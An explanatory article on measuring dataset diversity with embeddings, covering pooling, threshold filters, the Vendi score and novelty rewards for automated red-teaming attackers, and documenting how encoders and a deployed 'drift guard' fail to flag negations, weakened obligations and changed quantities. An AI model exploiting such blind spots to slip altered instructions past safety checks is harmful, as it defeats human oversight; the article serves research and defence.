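# Using a model's own embeddings to judge whether examples are different

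## How does a program decide that two examples are different?

Embedding-based diversity measurement is a family of methods for judging how much the examples in a dataset differ. A neural network turns each example, usually a text or an image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A program then compares the lists and treats examples with similar lists as similar. When there is too much material for people to read, AI developers use these comparisons to remove similar examples from training data, report how wide a range of cases a test covers, and steer automated attackers toward attacks they have not tried.

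These comparisons matter for safety because a small change in wording can reverse what a model should do. "Withhold the drug" and "administer the drug" share most of their words. If a program treats them as the same example, it may drop one from the training set and leave it out of tests. Whether that happens depends on the network that produces the embeddings, the rule that compares them, and the purpose of the comparison.

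### From a text to a list of numbers

The list of numbers is called an embedding, and the network that produces it is called an encoder. Most text encoders today are adapted language models. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token, layer by layer, using the tokens around it. A sentence of twelve tokens therefore produces twelve vectors. To compare it with a sentence of nine tokens, the program reduces each sentence's vectors to a single vector, a step called pooling.

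Mean pooling averages the token vectors, so for vectors x₁ to xₙ the embedding is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, uses this method on the vectors of the last layer and then scales the result to length 1. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, which is the only one computed from the whole text in a model that reads from left to right. *GEM* (2026), a model that both writes text and embeds it, adds a special token at the end of the text for this purpose.

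A language model that has only learned to predict words has had no direct reason to put similar sentences close together. Contrastive training supplies one. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the network so that partners move closer and other texts move apart. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes this as the dominant recipe for modern encoders. The usual loss, InfoNCE, treats the task as a multiple-choice test. For a text a with true partner b, it is

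−log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(a, bⱼ)/τ) ],

where s is the similarity of two embeddings, the sum runs over the true partner and all the wrong candidates, and τ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. The loss falls as the true partner stands out from the rest.

The training pairs therefore determine which texts an encoder places close together. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), which presents a family of encoders built on the Qwen3 language models, used a Qwen3 model to write training data about which texts are relevant to which. Relevance is a sensible target for search, but a passage that affirms a claim and one that denies it can both be good results for the same query, so training for search may do little to separate their embeddings.

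The standard comparison between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A cosine of −1 does not imply opposite meanings. A sentence and its negation usually have a high cosine because they share a topic and most of their words.

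Pooling can also lose differences present in the token vectors, because two quite different sets of vectors can have the same average. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Mean Pooling Works* on all pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two texts have nearly the same average but their token vectors are spread differently around it. BERT, an older language model without contrastive training, averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, an encoder made from BERT by contrastive training, averaged 0.018. Contrastive training usually lowered the score, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, higher than the 0.242 of the MiniLM model it was trained from.

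That result matters for choosing where the embeddings come from, a choice every user of these methods makes, often without noticing. They can come from a separate encoder, trained for comparison and independent of the target model, which is the model that developers are training, attacking or evaluating. Or they can be the target model's own embeddings, taken from its internal activations. These are attractive because they reflect distinctions the target model itself computes, but they usually come without contrastive training, and they share the target model's confusions.

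### The threshold filter

A diversity filter drops examples that are too similar to ones already kept. *ELTEX* (2025), a method for generating synthetic training data, computes the similarity of each new item to every item in the collection and keeps the new item only if the highest similarity is below a threshold. The result depends on the order in which items arrive, because the filter keeps the first of two similar items and drops the second.

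Comparing every pair of examples takes a lot of computation when the collection is large. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes SemDeDup, a widely used method that avoids most of these comparisons. SemDeDup embeds all the examples, groups the embeddings into clusters, looks for pairs above the cosine threshold only within each cluster, and removes the redundant examples.

General-purpose cleaning tools can apply embedding filters to preference data, which records which of two answers people or models judged better. *CuratorKIT* (2026), for example, handles preference pairs and offers an embedding filter alongside filters for exact copies and for overlapping strings of characters. Developers also use embedding filters to trim the pool of candidate prompts for an evaluation. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models (the models that score answers during training), embedded prompts with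 EmbeddingGemma-300M, grouped those with a cosine similarity above 0.70, and kept one prompt per group.

A filter can treat two examples as the same when they differ in a way that matters (a false merge), or as different when they are the same for the purpose at hand (a false split). Raising the similarity threshold reduces false merges but increases false splits. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) reports both errors with a single encoder, BGE-large, used to remove repeated claims from a fact-checking system. At a threshold of 0.80, "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" could count as duplicates. At 0.95, the filter failed to match "X said Y" with "According to X, Y". The final threshold was 0.92.

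The phrase "for the purpose at hand" matters in those definitions because whether two examples are duplicates depends on the purpose, which an encoder can't determine. Two phrasings of one harmful request are duplicates for someone counting topics, but someone testing whether a model's refusals survive rewording needs them as separate test cases, and merging them would defeat the test.

A threshold that works in one setting also does not carry over to another. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which compares benchmark items with training data, the useful threshold for spotting true duplicates was between 0.5 and 0.6, far below the 0.92 that suited Tran and colleagues' claims. Sometimes no threshold works. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports that, with the encoder E5-base, simple paraphrases scored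 above 0.95, but a statement and its negation often did too, so the developers had to add separate rules for negations and numbers.

### Coverage metrics and the Vendi score

A filter accepts or rejects one example at a time, while a coverage metric gives a single number for how widely a whole set is spread. Developers report such numbers for training collections and evaluation sets, and red-teamers, who search for prompts that make a model misbehave, report them for the attacks they found. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and found that researchers had sometimes given the same calculation different names.

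The most common measure of a set's variety is mean pairwise distance, the average of 1 − cos(a, b) over all pairs in the set. It is easy to compute but rises more slowly as sets grow more varied. Suppose a large set is split into equal groups, with identical items within each group and a cosine of 0 between groups. Two groups give a mean distance of about 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, so each doubling of the number of groups adds less than the one before. Another approach divides the embedding space into clusters or grid cells and counts how many the set occupies, or measures how evenly the items fill them. The result depends on the size of the cells, and two opposite instructions that fall in the same cell add at most one to the count.

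The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, avoids the flattening. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species: ten equally common species count as ten, while one dominant species and nine rare ones count as little more than one. To do the same without named species, Friedman and Dieng start from a table K of the similarities between all n items, with 1 on the diagonal. They divide it by n and take its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers are never negative and add up to 1, and each can be read as the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

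Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ).

The score is 1 if all items are identical, and n if no two have anything in common. In the example of equal groups, the scores are 2, 4 and 8.

Now take three sentences: an instruction to withhold a study drug, an instruction to administer it, and a remark about train timetables. Let the two instructions have a cosine of 0.96 with each other and 0 with the remark. The figure of 0.96 is realistic. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, recorded 0.9608 for just such a pair with the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5. The similarity table, divided by 3, has these eigenvalues:

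- (1 + 0.96)/3 ≈ 0.653, for what the two instructions have in common;
- (1 − 0.96)/3 ≈ 0.013, for what separates them;
- 1/3 ≈ 0.333, for the timetable remark.

The entropy is about 0.702, and its exponential is about 2.02, whereas a reader would count three distinct sentences. The difference between giving a patient a drug and withholding it receives 1.3 percent of the weight.

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
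|---|---|---|
| One instruction and the timetable remark | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| The same, plus an exact copy of the instruction | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| The same, plus the opposite instruction | 0.68 | 2.02 |
| The same, plus a third unrelated sentence | 1.00 | 3.00 |

On either measure, the opposite instruction adds hardly more than a copy would. A filter with a threshold of 0.95 would delete one of the two instructions. Frias found that this is the default in the redundancy filter of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications. The second row also shows that adding a duplicate changes the Vendi score, even though the variety of the set stays the same. *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, by Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, criticizes the score for this.

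A distinction that the encoder barely represents can barely raise the score, unless the formula has a setting that magnifies small differences. DCScore, from *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), measures how reliably each item could be told apart from the others, and a "temperature" controls how finely. For the three sentences above, it gives 1.43 at a temperature of 1 and 2.96 at a temperature of 0.01. But the low temperature magnifies every difference. A harmless paraphrase with a cosine of 0.96 would raise the score exactly as much as the reversed instruction, which has the same cosine, and no formula that receives only the similarities can tell the two apart.

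Su and colleagues also found that diversity measures could no longer track variety of topic in Wikipedia sentences when they replaced encoders of meaning with one that responds to writing style. A common safeguard is to repeat the calculation with several encoders, as in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), where the main conclusions held across five. This guards against the oddities of one encoder, but is less effective when similar training has given all of them the same blind spot.

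The Vendi score depends on two further choices that are unrelated to the content of the data. The first is the kernel, the function that turns a pair of embeddings into a similarity. Common kernels include cosine similarity and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the embeddings and σ is a width that the user picks. With the Gaussian kernel, the three sentences score 1.89 when σ = 1 and 3.00 when σ = 0.1. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which scores groups of five language models, one kernel produced semantic scores so close together that the cut-offs for the 200 most diverse groups lay between 1.010 and 1.020, on a scale that runs to 5. The paper therefore uses each score only to rank groups on the same measure. A kernel can also compare things other than embeddings, such as the gradients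 that examples produce in training.

The Vendi score also depends on sample size. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) proved in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as a sample from the same source grows, so 10,000 prompts can look more diverse than 1,000 just because there are more of them. How long the score keeps rising depends on the kernel. With a cosine kernel, it cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) found in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* that the cosine score had nearly levelled off at 5,000 ImageNet photographs, embedded in 768 dimensions by the image encoder DINOv2. With a Gaussian kernel, the score was still rising at 20,000. Two Vendi scores are comparable only if they use the same encoder, kernel and number of items.

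### The novelty reward

In automated red-teaming, one model writes attack prompts and a grader checks whether the target model responded badly. If the attacking model is rewarded only for success, it tends to find one prompt that works and repeat it. A novelty reward adds to its score when a prompt is far from earlier ones.

Later systems have followed the design in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). The program embeds each new prompt with a separate sentence encoder, computes its cosine similarity to the earlier prompts, and gives a higher reward when that similarity is lower. Another term rewards low overlap in wording. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains an attacker, defender and grader together, uses both terms to penalize new attacks that resemble ones that have already succeeded.

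*DiveR-CT* (2024) identified a loophole in averaging similarity over the whole history. Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts and the attacker finds a new prompt with a cosine similarity of 0 to all of them. If it submits that prompt again, the average similarity rises from 0 to about 0.0001, so the copy earns almost the full novelty reward. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each prompt only with its nearest neighbours in the history. With just the single nearest neighbour, an exact copy has a similarity of 1 and earns no novelty reward.

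Comparing each prompt with its nearest neighbour closes that loophole, but the encoder's errors still affect the reward. Suppose novelty is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the closest earlier prompt. A prompt that reverses an earlier instruction, but has a similarity of 0.96 to it, gets a reward of only 0.04. This false merge trains the attacker to search elsewhere. An old attack in a new disguise gets nearly as much reward as a new kind of attack if the disguise moves its embedding far enough.

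## Which safety-relevant differences do embeddings fail to register?

A cosine of 0.96 between an instruction and its reversal could be a rare case. Measuring how common such false merges are requires contrast pairs, which are texts with nearly the same wording that call for different behaviour. It also requires a way to compare encoders, because a cosine of 0.7 is high for one encoder and ordinary for another.

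### Safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording

XSTest is a 2023 test set for catching chatbots that refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, because of an alarming word. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types, and pairs 200 of them with unsafe counterparts. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) wrote the 50 missing unsafe prompts and measured the similarity within all 250 pairs using 11 encoders.

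The encoders' raw cosines were not comparable. For 250,000 random pairings of prompts from another dataset, the average cosine was 0.09 with SBERT-all and 0.72 with ST5-Base. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled each cosine:

cos_norm = (cos − m) / (1 − m),

where m is the encoder's average for random pairs. A score of 0 means that two prompts are no closer than random ones, and 1 means that their embeddings point the same way. These are the averages over the 11 encoders:

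| What separates the safe prompt from the unsafe one | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|
| History: asking for facts or for a biased opinion | 0.64 |
| Context: a harmless setting or real life | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: a nonsensical group or a real one | 0.53 |
| Definition: explaining a harmful word or putting it to use | 0.52 |
| Privacy: a fictional character or a private person | 0.50 |
| Target: what the action is done to | 0.49 |
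| Homonym: a harmless or a harmful sense of a word | 0.42 |
| Privacy: a public body or a private person | 0.39 |
| Discrimination: a nonsensical action or a real one | 0.37 |
| Figurative or literal use of a violent word | 0.36 |

In one of the context pairs, the unsafe prompt is a request for the best way to steal a car, and the safe version adds "in GTA 4", a video game. The addition changes what a model should do but barely changes the topic. Pairs with figurative language are easier to separate because the topic changes too, as it does between killing a computer process and killing a person. The history pairs are the hardest. Why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to do so are questions about the same event, and most of the encoders hardly separated them.

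The rescaling also shows why a threshold chosen for one encoder may not suit another. SBERT-all and ST5-Base have almost the same normalised similarity for the context pairs, 0.65 and 0.64, but their average raw cosines are 0.68 and 0.90. A filter with a threshold of 0.85 would keep both prompts of a typical pair with SBERT-all and delete one with ST5-Base. Coverage metrics have the same problem. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) embedded the same sentences with three encoders, and the mean pairwise distance settled at about 0.6 for bge-large, 0.2 for e5-large and 0.8 for all-mpnet.

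The choice of encoder mattered even after rescaling. LLM2vec-Mistral, which is built from a large language model, gave the context pairs a similarity of 0.43. Within the ST5 family, similarity on those pairs fell from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.56 for the largest. But scores on general embedding benchmarks did not predict how well an encoder registered such differences. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 turn 939 harmful requests into safe ones with small edits, producing five versions of each, and kept the version closest to the original. LLM2vec-Llama3, the stronger model on those benchmarks, gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for LLM2vec-Mistral.

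These encoders are now outdated, and the prompts were all short, simple and in English. The comparison also lacks a control, because Kim and colleagues did not measure paraphrases of the same prompts. A similarity of 0.59 causes false merges only if harmless paraphrases score about as low.

Newer work on safety labels finds that embeddings often contain safety information that cosine similarity does not reveal. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) averaged the embeddings of safe responses and scored new responses by their cosine similarity to that average. It evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance. Across two human-labelled datasets and four encoders (all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all-mpnet-base-v2 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct), the AUROC was between 0.457 and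 0.545. On one dataset, response length was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.595.

Kadadekar then scored the same embeddings along the direction from the unsafe average to the safe average, and the AUROC rose to between 0.588 and 0.738. A safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt share its topic, so both lie near the average safe answer. The topic cancels out only when answers are also compared with unsafe ones. A diversity filter receives only similarities, so it can't use this direction. A small network can learn the distinction if it trains on safety labels. The 86-million-parameter classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reached an F1 score of 85.56 on XSTest, where 100 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms.

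### Separating meaning from word overlap

Many demonstrations that embeddings ignore meaning have a flaw, which Frias described in an August 2026 audit of cosine thresholds in AI agent software. The obvious test is to write one version of an instruction that reverses it and another that restates it, then check which has the higher cosine with the original. But people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and they restate it by replacing most of the words. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. In the audit's texts, the natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatements had 0.06. A low cosine for the restatement may therefore reflect only the new wording.

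On this naive test, the encoders scored far below chance. Frias ran nine configurations of seven encoders on two tasks, judging whether two hypotheses are the same and whether a constraint survives rewriting. In 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, the AUROC was exactly 0, meaning every reversal had a higher cosine similarity than every restatement. In the other five, it was at most 0.04.

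To separate the two influences, Frias wrote four variants of each starting sentence:

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | A light paraphrase | A full restatement |
| Opposite decision | A minimal reversal | A reversal in fresh words |

Comparing down a column tests whether the embeddings register the decision when overlap is constant, and comparing along a row tests whether they register wording when the decision is constant. The embeddings registered wording more reliably. The AUROC for telling high overlap from low was at least 0.975 in every configuration, while the AUROC for the decision ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, depending on the encoder and the task.

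The best encoders did even better at the task that matters most for a filter, telling a light paraphrase from a minimal reversal. BGE had an AUROC of 0.90 on the hypotheses and 0.79 on the constraints, and mxbai had 0.895 and 0.82. An AUROC of 0.90 means that a random paraphrase has a higher cosine with the original than a random reversal nine times out of ten, even though both share most of their words with the original. These encoders can therefore represent negation, contrary to the common claim that embeddings cannot. The claim may hold for other encoders, since nomic-embed-text-v1.5, in the configuration the audited system used, stayed near chance on the same task, at 0.535 on the hypotheses and 0.440 on the constraints.

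This only partly helps diversity filters, because a filter applies one threshold to every pair, and the best threshold in the audit shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs. Frias also tried five thresholds taken from existing software and vendors' advice. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes so that 0.5 is chance, had a median of 0.525 and never exceeded 0.700. Real collections also resemble the naive test more than the balanced one, because people write close reversals and distant restatements.

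A stricter threshold reduces the errors but also finds far fewer matches. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured this in systems that reuse a stored answer when a new question's embedding is close to an old one's. In these systems, a false match gives the user the answer to a different question. For a set of search queries, a threshold of 0.80 produced a stored answer for 85.6 percent of queries, with an error rate of 34.3 percent. At 0.99, the error rate fell to 1.37 percent, but only 10.9 percent of queries got a stored answer. A deduplication filter that strict would leave most of the repetition in place.

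The audit also covered a deployed safety check, a "drift guard" meant to raise an alarm when rewriting changes an instruction's meaning. It used nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and raised the alarm at cosines below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning, including the change from "withhold" to "administer" the study drug, which had a cosine of 0.9608. The lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.832, so the guard caught none of them. It also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. LangChain's redundancy filter, at its default threshold, deleted the disagreeing document 20 to 90 percent of the time.

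The audit was small, with 10 pairs per task in each cell of the design and one annotator to label them. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end. One model generated the texts, which were mostly short software and clinical instructions. The 95 percent confidence interval around BGE's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons between paraphrases and reversals were clearly better than chance. The ranking of the encoders is therefore uncertain, though the drift guard's failure does not depend on such fine statistics.

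### Negation, obligation and quantity

Negation gets most of the attention in this literature, yet it was not the drift guard's worst class of edit. Frias calculated how well the guard's cosines separated each class from faithful rewrites, on one set of texts from the project itself and another from a separate writing session:

| Edit | AUROC, project's texts | AUROC, separate texts |
|---|---|---|
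| Deleting a constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Changing a quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Weakening an obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |

Negated instructions were hard to distinguish from faithful rewrites using embeddings. Instructions with weakened obligations or changed quantities nearly always appeared closer to the original than faithful rewrites did. Word overlap is probably the reason again, since changing "must" to "should" replaces one word, while a faithful rewrite changes many. The failure still matters because safety rules consist largely of such words, which specify what a system must do, how much it may do and when it has to stop.

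*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared each sentence with a negated copy and with a second sentence whose similarity to the first had been rated by people. With bge-large-en-v1.5, the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a near-perfect paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. Averaged over eight encoders, the negation was closer to the original than the second sentence was in about 23 percent of cases when people had rated the second sentence as nearly equivalent to the original, and in 52 percent when they had rated it as roughly equivalent. The paraphrases differ from the originals in more words than the negations do, so these figures reflect word overlap as well as meaning, as Frias's naive test did.

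Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, compared edits of the same size by inserting one word into each sentence, either "not" or a harmless article such as "the". With GroNLP, a Dutch encoder from 2019, "not" moved the embeddings of short job-skill descriptions further than an article did, and the two sets of cosine similarities between original and edited versions overlapped by only 2 percent. With FastText, an even older method, "not" moved the embedding less than an article did. An encoder can evidently give one short word heavy weight, though many do not. Encoders that match descriptions to audio can have the same weakness. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound moved WAVE-7B's embedding only 12 percent as far as naming a different sound did.

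Differences in certainty and obligation, which linguists call modality, have been studied less. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare "Global warming is real" with related claims. The claim that global warming is a hoax had a similarity score of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for the claim that there is no doubt that it is real. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), language models rewrote scientific findings to sound more or less certain, usually by changing a few words. The median cosine with the original, measured with the encoder mdbr-leaf-mt, stayed close to 1. The paper reasonably took this as a sign that the rewriting had preserved the rest of the meaning, but a filter with the same encoder would tend to treat "may cause" and "causes" as duplicates.

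*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embeddings register differences in quantity, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, one question asks who owns over 15 percent of a company, and the answers say that an investor owns 20 percent or 5 percent. The correct answer should have the higher cosine similarity with the question. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, it did 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Encoders made from large language models averaged 56 percent, and older types averaged 51 percent. Accuracy also depended heavily on the number format. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74 percent on numbers such as 0.8 but only about 49 percent on four-digit integers.

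To pass this test, an embedding must reflect that 20 is more than 15, whereas a diversity filter only needs the embeddings of "20 percent" and "5 percent" to be far enough apart. An encoder could therefore fail the test and still keep those two answers separate. But if it doesn't separate them, the filter could miss differences that matter for safety. In Deng and colleagues' motivating example, notes recording a blood pressure of 120/80 and of 180/110 are nearly identical in wording, but only one describes a patient in danger.

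### Why small edits vanish in long texts

Mean pooling makes the problem worse as texts grow, and simple geometry shows how quickly. Take a text of 200 tokens whose token vectors each have length 1 and whose average has length 0.5. The sum of the vectors then has length 100. Now replace one token vector with any other vector of length 1. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so the sum moves by at most 2. Moving the tip of an arrow of length 100 by 2 can turn it by an angle θ whose sine is at most 2/100. The cosine between the old embedding and the new one is therefore

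cos θ ≥ √(1 − 0.02²) ≈ 0.9998.

No deduplication threshold in ordinary use would keep those two texts apart. With n tokens, an average of length r, and k changed vectors, the lower limit is √(1 − (2k/nr)²), provided that 2k is smaller than nr. With r fixed at 0.5, it gives:

| Tokens in the text | Token vectors changed | Lowest possible cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.943 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.9998 |
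| 200 | 20 | 0.917 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 0.99995 |

The calculation assumes that the other token vectors stay fixed, but in a real encoder a "not" can shift the vectors of the whole sentence, which helps explain how the better encoders separate reversals at all. The limit therefore applies to edits whose effect stays local, and it weakens only to the extent that the encoder spreads that effect through the text.

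Gao and colleagues worked out a related effect for whole sentences. If a text's embedding is the average of k sentence vectors of length 1, and the mean pairwise distance between those vectors is D, then the average distance from the text's embedding to its own sentences is

1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k).

For ten sentences with D = 0.6, the distance is 0.32, so the text has an average cosine of only 0.68 with its own sentences. With D = 0.2, the distance is 0.09. The relation held approximately when bge-large embedded whole ten-sentence passages instead of averaging sentence embeddings. Passages with more varied sentences had embeddings further from those of their sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Gao and colleagues conclude that changes of subject within a text dilute its embedding more than length alone does. They also prove that averaging each vector with randomly chosen others lowers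 the mean pairwise distance of a set, so a collection of long, mixed documents can look less diverse than the sentences inside it.

Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, had a language model rewrite pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations, either keeping the meaning or changing it. One method they tested embedded each rewritten pair with the encoder SONAR and measured its cosine distance to the nearest pair in the regulations. Among the pairs it classified, this method passed 1,185 of the 4,751 altered ones as faithful, but wrongly flagged only 6 of the 10,606 faithful ones. Kersting and colleagues relate the missed changes to cosine distance's known difficulty with a negation inside a larger context.

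Agent transcripts are the hardest case. A transcript records everything an AI agent read and did during a task, often over many thousands of tokens, and one action can decide whether the run was safe. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go wrong without any attacker, allows for transcripts that are unsafe because of a single risky step, such as a mistaken payment or an unauthorized disclosure. In an example from *ATBench* (2026), an agent reuses an identifier from a much earlier support task to delete a group membership without confirmation. The deletion also queues 14 open tickets to be unassigned. A safe version of that transcript could be identical until the agent stops to ask for confirmation. By the calculation above, if the two versions differ in 50 token vectors out of 20,000, their cosine is at least 0.99995.

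Some encoders would not process the decisive step if it comes late in a long transcript. With the standard settings that Kadadekar used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 truncates its input to 256 tokens and all-mpnet-base-v2 to 384, so any later text has no effect on the embedding.

One remedy is to embed each step separately. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does this for each action and each response from the environment, then trains another network on the sequence of embeddings to predict whether the agent will complete its task. A diversity filter could also embed steps separately, and treat two transcripts as duplicates only if every step in one has a close match in the other. That would stop the rest of the transcript from hiding the decisive step. It would not help if the encoder gives "delete the record" and "keep the record" similar embeddings.

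### Repairs to the encoder

The least invasive repairs, called adapters, adjust the encoder's output without changing the encoder. Cao's adapter uses example triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation to calculate how much each embedding dimension helps to place the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation. It then gives the helpful dimensions more weight. Across eight encoders, the share of cases in which the paraphrase was closer rose from 77 to 82 percent, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only one point. On a harder three-way test that combines negation with antonyms, training on 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59 to 74 percent. The weights reflect only the distinction in the training examples, so differences in quantity or obligation would need their own examples.

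Retraining the encoder has a larger effect. Truong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then used these for contrastive training of all-mpnet-base-v2. In one of their tests, a model must rank two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries. The success rate rose from 8 to 41 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, but the average score on general retrieval tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

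In their training data, Truong and colleagues treated the negated sentence as a wrong match and the hedged sentence as a correct one, so training pulls "I will probably go to school" towards "I will go to school". That is sensible for search, but for a filter that has to distinguish "must" from "should", it could strengthen the merge that Frias found most often.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, measured how much retrieval worsens when encoders are trained to separate near-misses. They trained one version of each of four encoders on ordinary question-and-answer data, and a second version on that kind of data plus near-misses, which made up about a fifth of the enlarged set. The near-misses were sentences with a negation added, the roles swapped ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog") or a spatial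 relation reversed. On search tasks outside the training data, the second version's score on a standard ranking measure was 8 to 9 percent lower for MiniLM-L6, MiniLM-L12 and GTE-Small, and 40 percent lower for GTE-ModernBERT-base. The near-miss training clearly moved negations and spatial reversals further from the original sentences, but the improvement for swapped roles was less definite.

Their explanation is that a single vector has limited capacity and must represent topic as well as word order and negation. To keep texts on the same topic together, an encoder places a sentence near the sum of its parts, and that sum is the same in any order. Each configuration was trained for only about four minutes, so the 40 percent drop may be partly due to the training recipe, but Truong and colleagues' result on a different dataset points the same way. A developer who needs the encoder only for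 deduplication might accept worse search results, although an encoder that groups topics badly will also produce more false splits.

Ralev and colleagues recommend using the encoder to find candidates and a separate verifier to make the final decision. The verifier receives a table of cosines between every token of one text and every token of the other. MaxSim, a popular way to summarize such a table, averages the highest cosine for each token. It failed on the near-misses, because every word of "the dog bit the man" has a good match in "the man bit the dog". A small transformer trained on the patterns in the table did separate them. In a diversity filter, such a verifier could check each proposed duplicate before the filter deletes it.

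Work on images also supports handling logic separately from the similarity score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, which embeds images and captions in the same space, on queries for images without a given object. An image without the object outscored one with it only 11 percent of the time. For five variants of CLIP with extra training on composition or negation, the figure was between 9 and 19 percent. Using the original CLIP to score the presence of the object, then subtracting that score from 1, raised the figure to 89 percent. For text, the equivalent would be to extract negations, obligations and numbers separately and compare them by explicit rules.

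Any such repair needs to be tested on texts its developers didn't write. Frias used mxbai, the encoder that did best in the balanced design, in the drift guard and got a balanced accuracy of 0.433 on the texts from the separate writing session. A rule that took word overlap into account scored 0.750 on the project's own texts and 0.533 on the separate ones. A model that reads both texts together and judges whether one contradicts the other fell from an AUROC of 0.831 to 0.533.

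## What changes when the embeddings come from the model being tested?

A separate encoder groups texts by whatever its training rewarded, which may have little to do with how the target model treats them. Taking the embeddings from the target's own activations avoids that mismatch. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) does this twice in an early red-teaming procedure for attacking a model without a ready-made detector for bad outputs. The researchers first sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl and embedded each one using the last layer's activations at its last token. They then clustered the embeddings and drew sentences from every cluster so that common kinds would not crowd out rare ones. Once labelled, these sentences were used to train a classifier for toxic text.

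Casper and colleagues also used the target's embeddings to reward novelty when they trained another model, GPT-2-large, to write attack prompts. The reward combined the classifier's confidence that the target's completion was toxic with the cosine distances between the target's embeddings of the prompts in each batch. On average, 31 percent of completions under attack were toxic, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the unprompted sentences. When the researchers removed the distance term, the attacker produced repetitive prompts made almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic.

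That comparison shows that the attacker needed some reward for diversity. It doesn't show that the reward had to use the tested model's own embeddings, because Casper and colleagues didn't try a separate encoder on GPT-2-xl. In a second experiment, on GPT-3, they had to use a dedicated encoder, GPT-3-text-ada-002, because OpenAI's interface didn't expose the model's activations. Outside testers of closed models still have this problem.

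### Why the target's activations might be a better guide

The main argument for using a model's own embeddings is that the model can't respond differently to two prompts unless its activations differ somewhere. If the target refuses one prompt and answers another, and the difference isn't due to random sampling, some internal vector must differ between them. A separate encoder doesn't guarantee this. If it was trained to ignore typos, its embedding may barely change when a misspelling turns a refusal into an answer.

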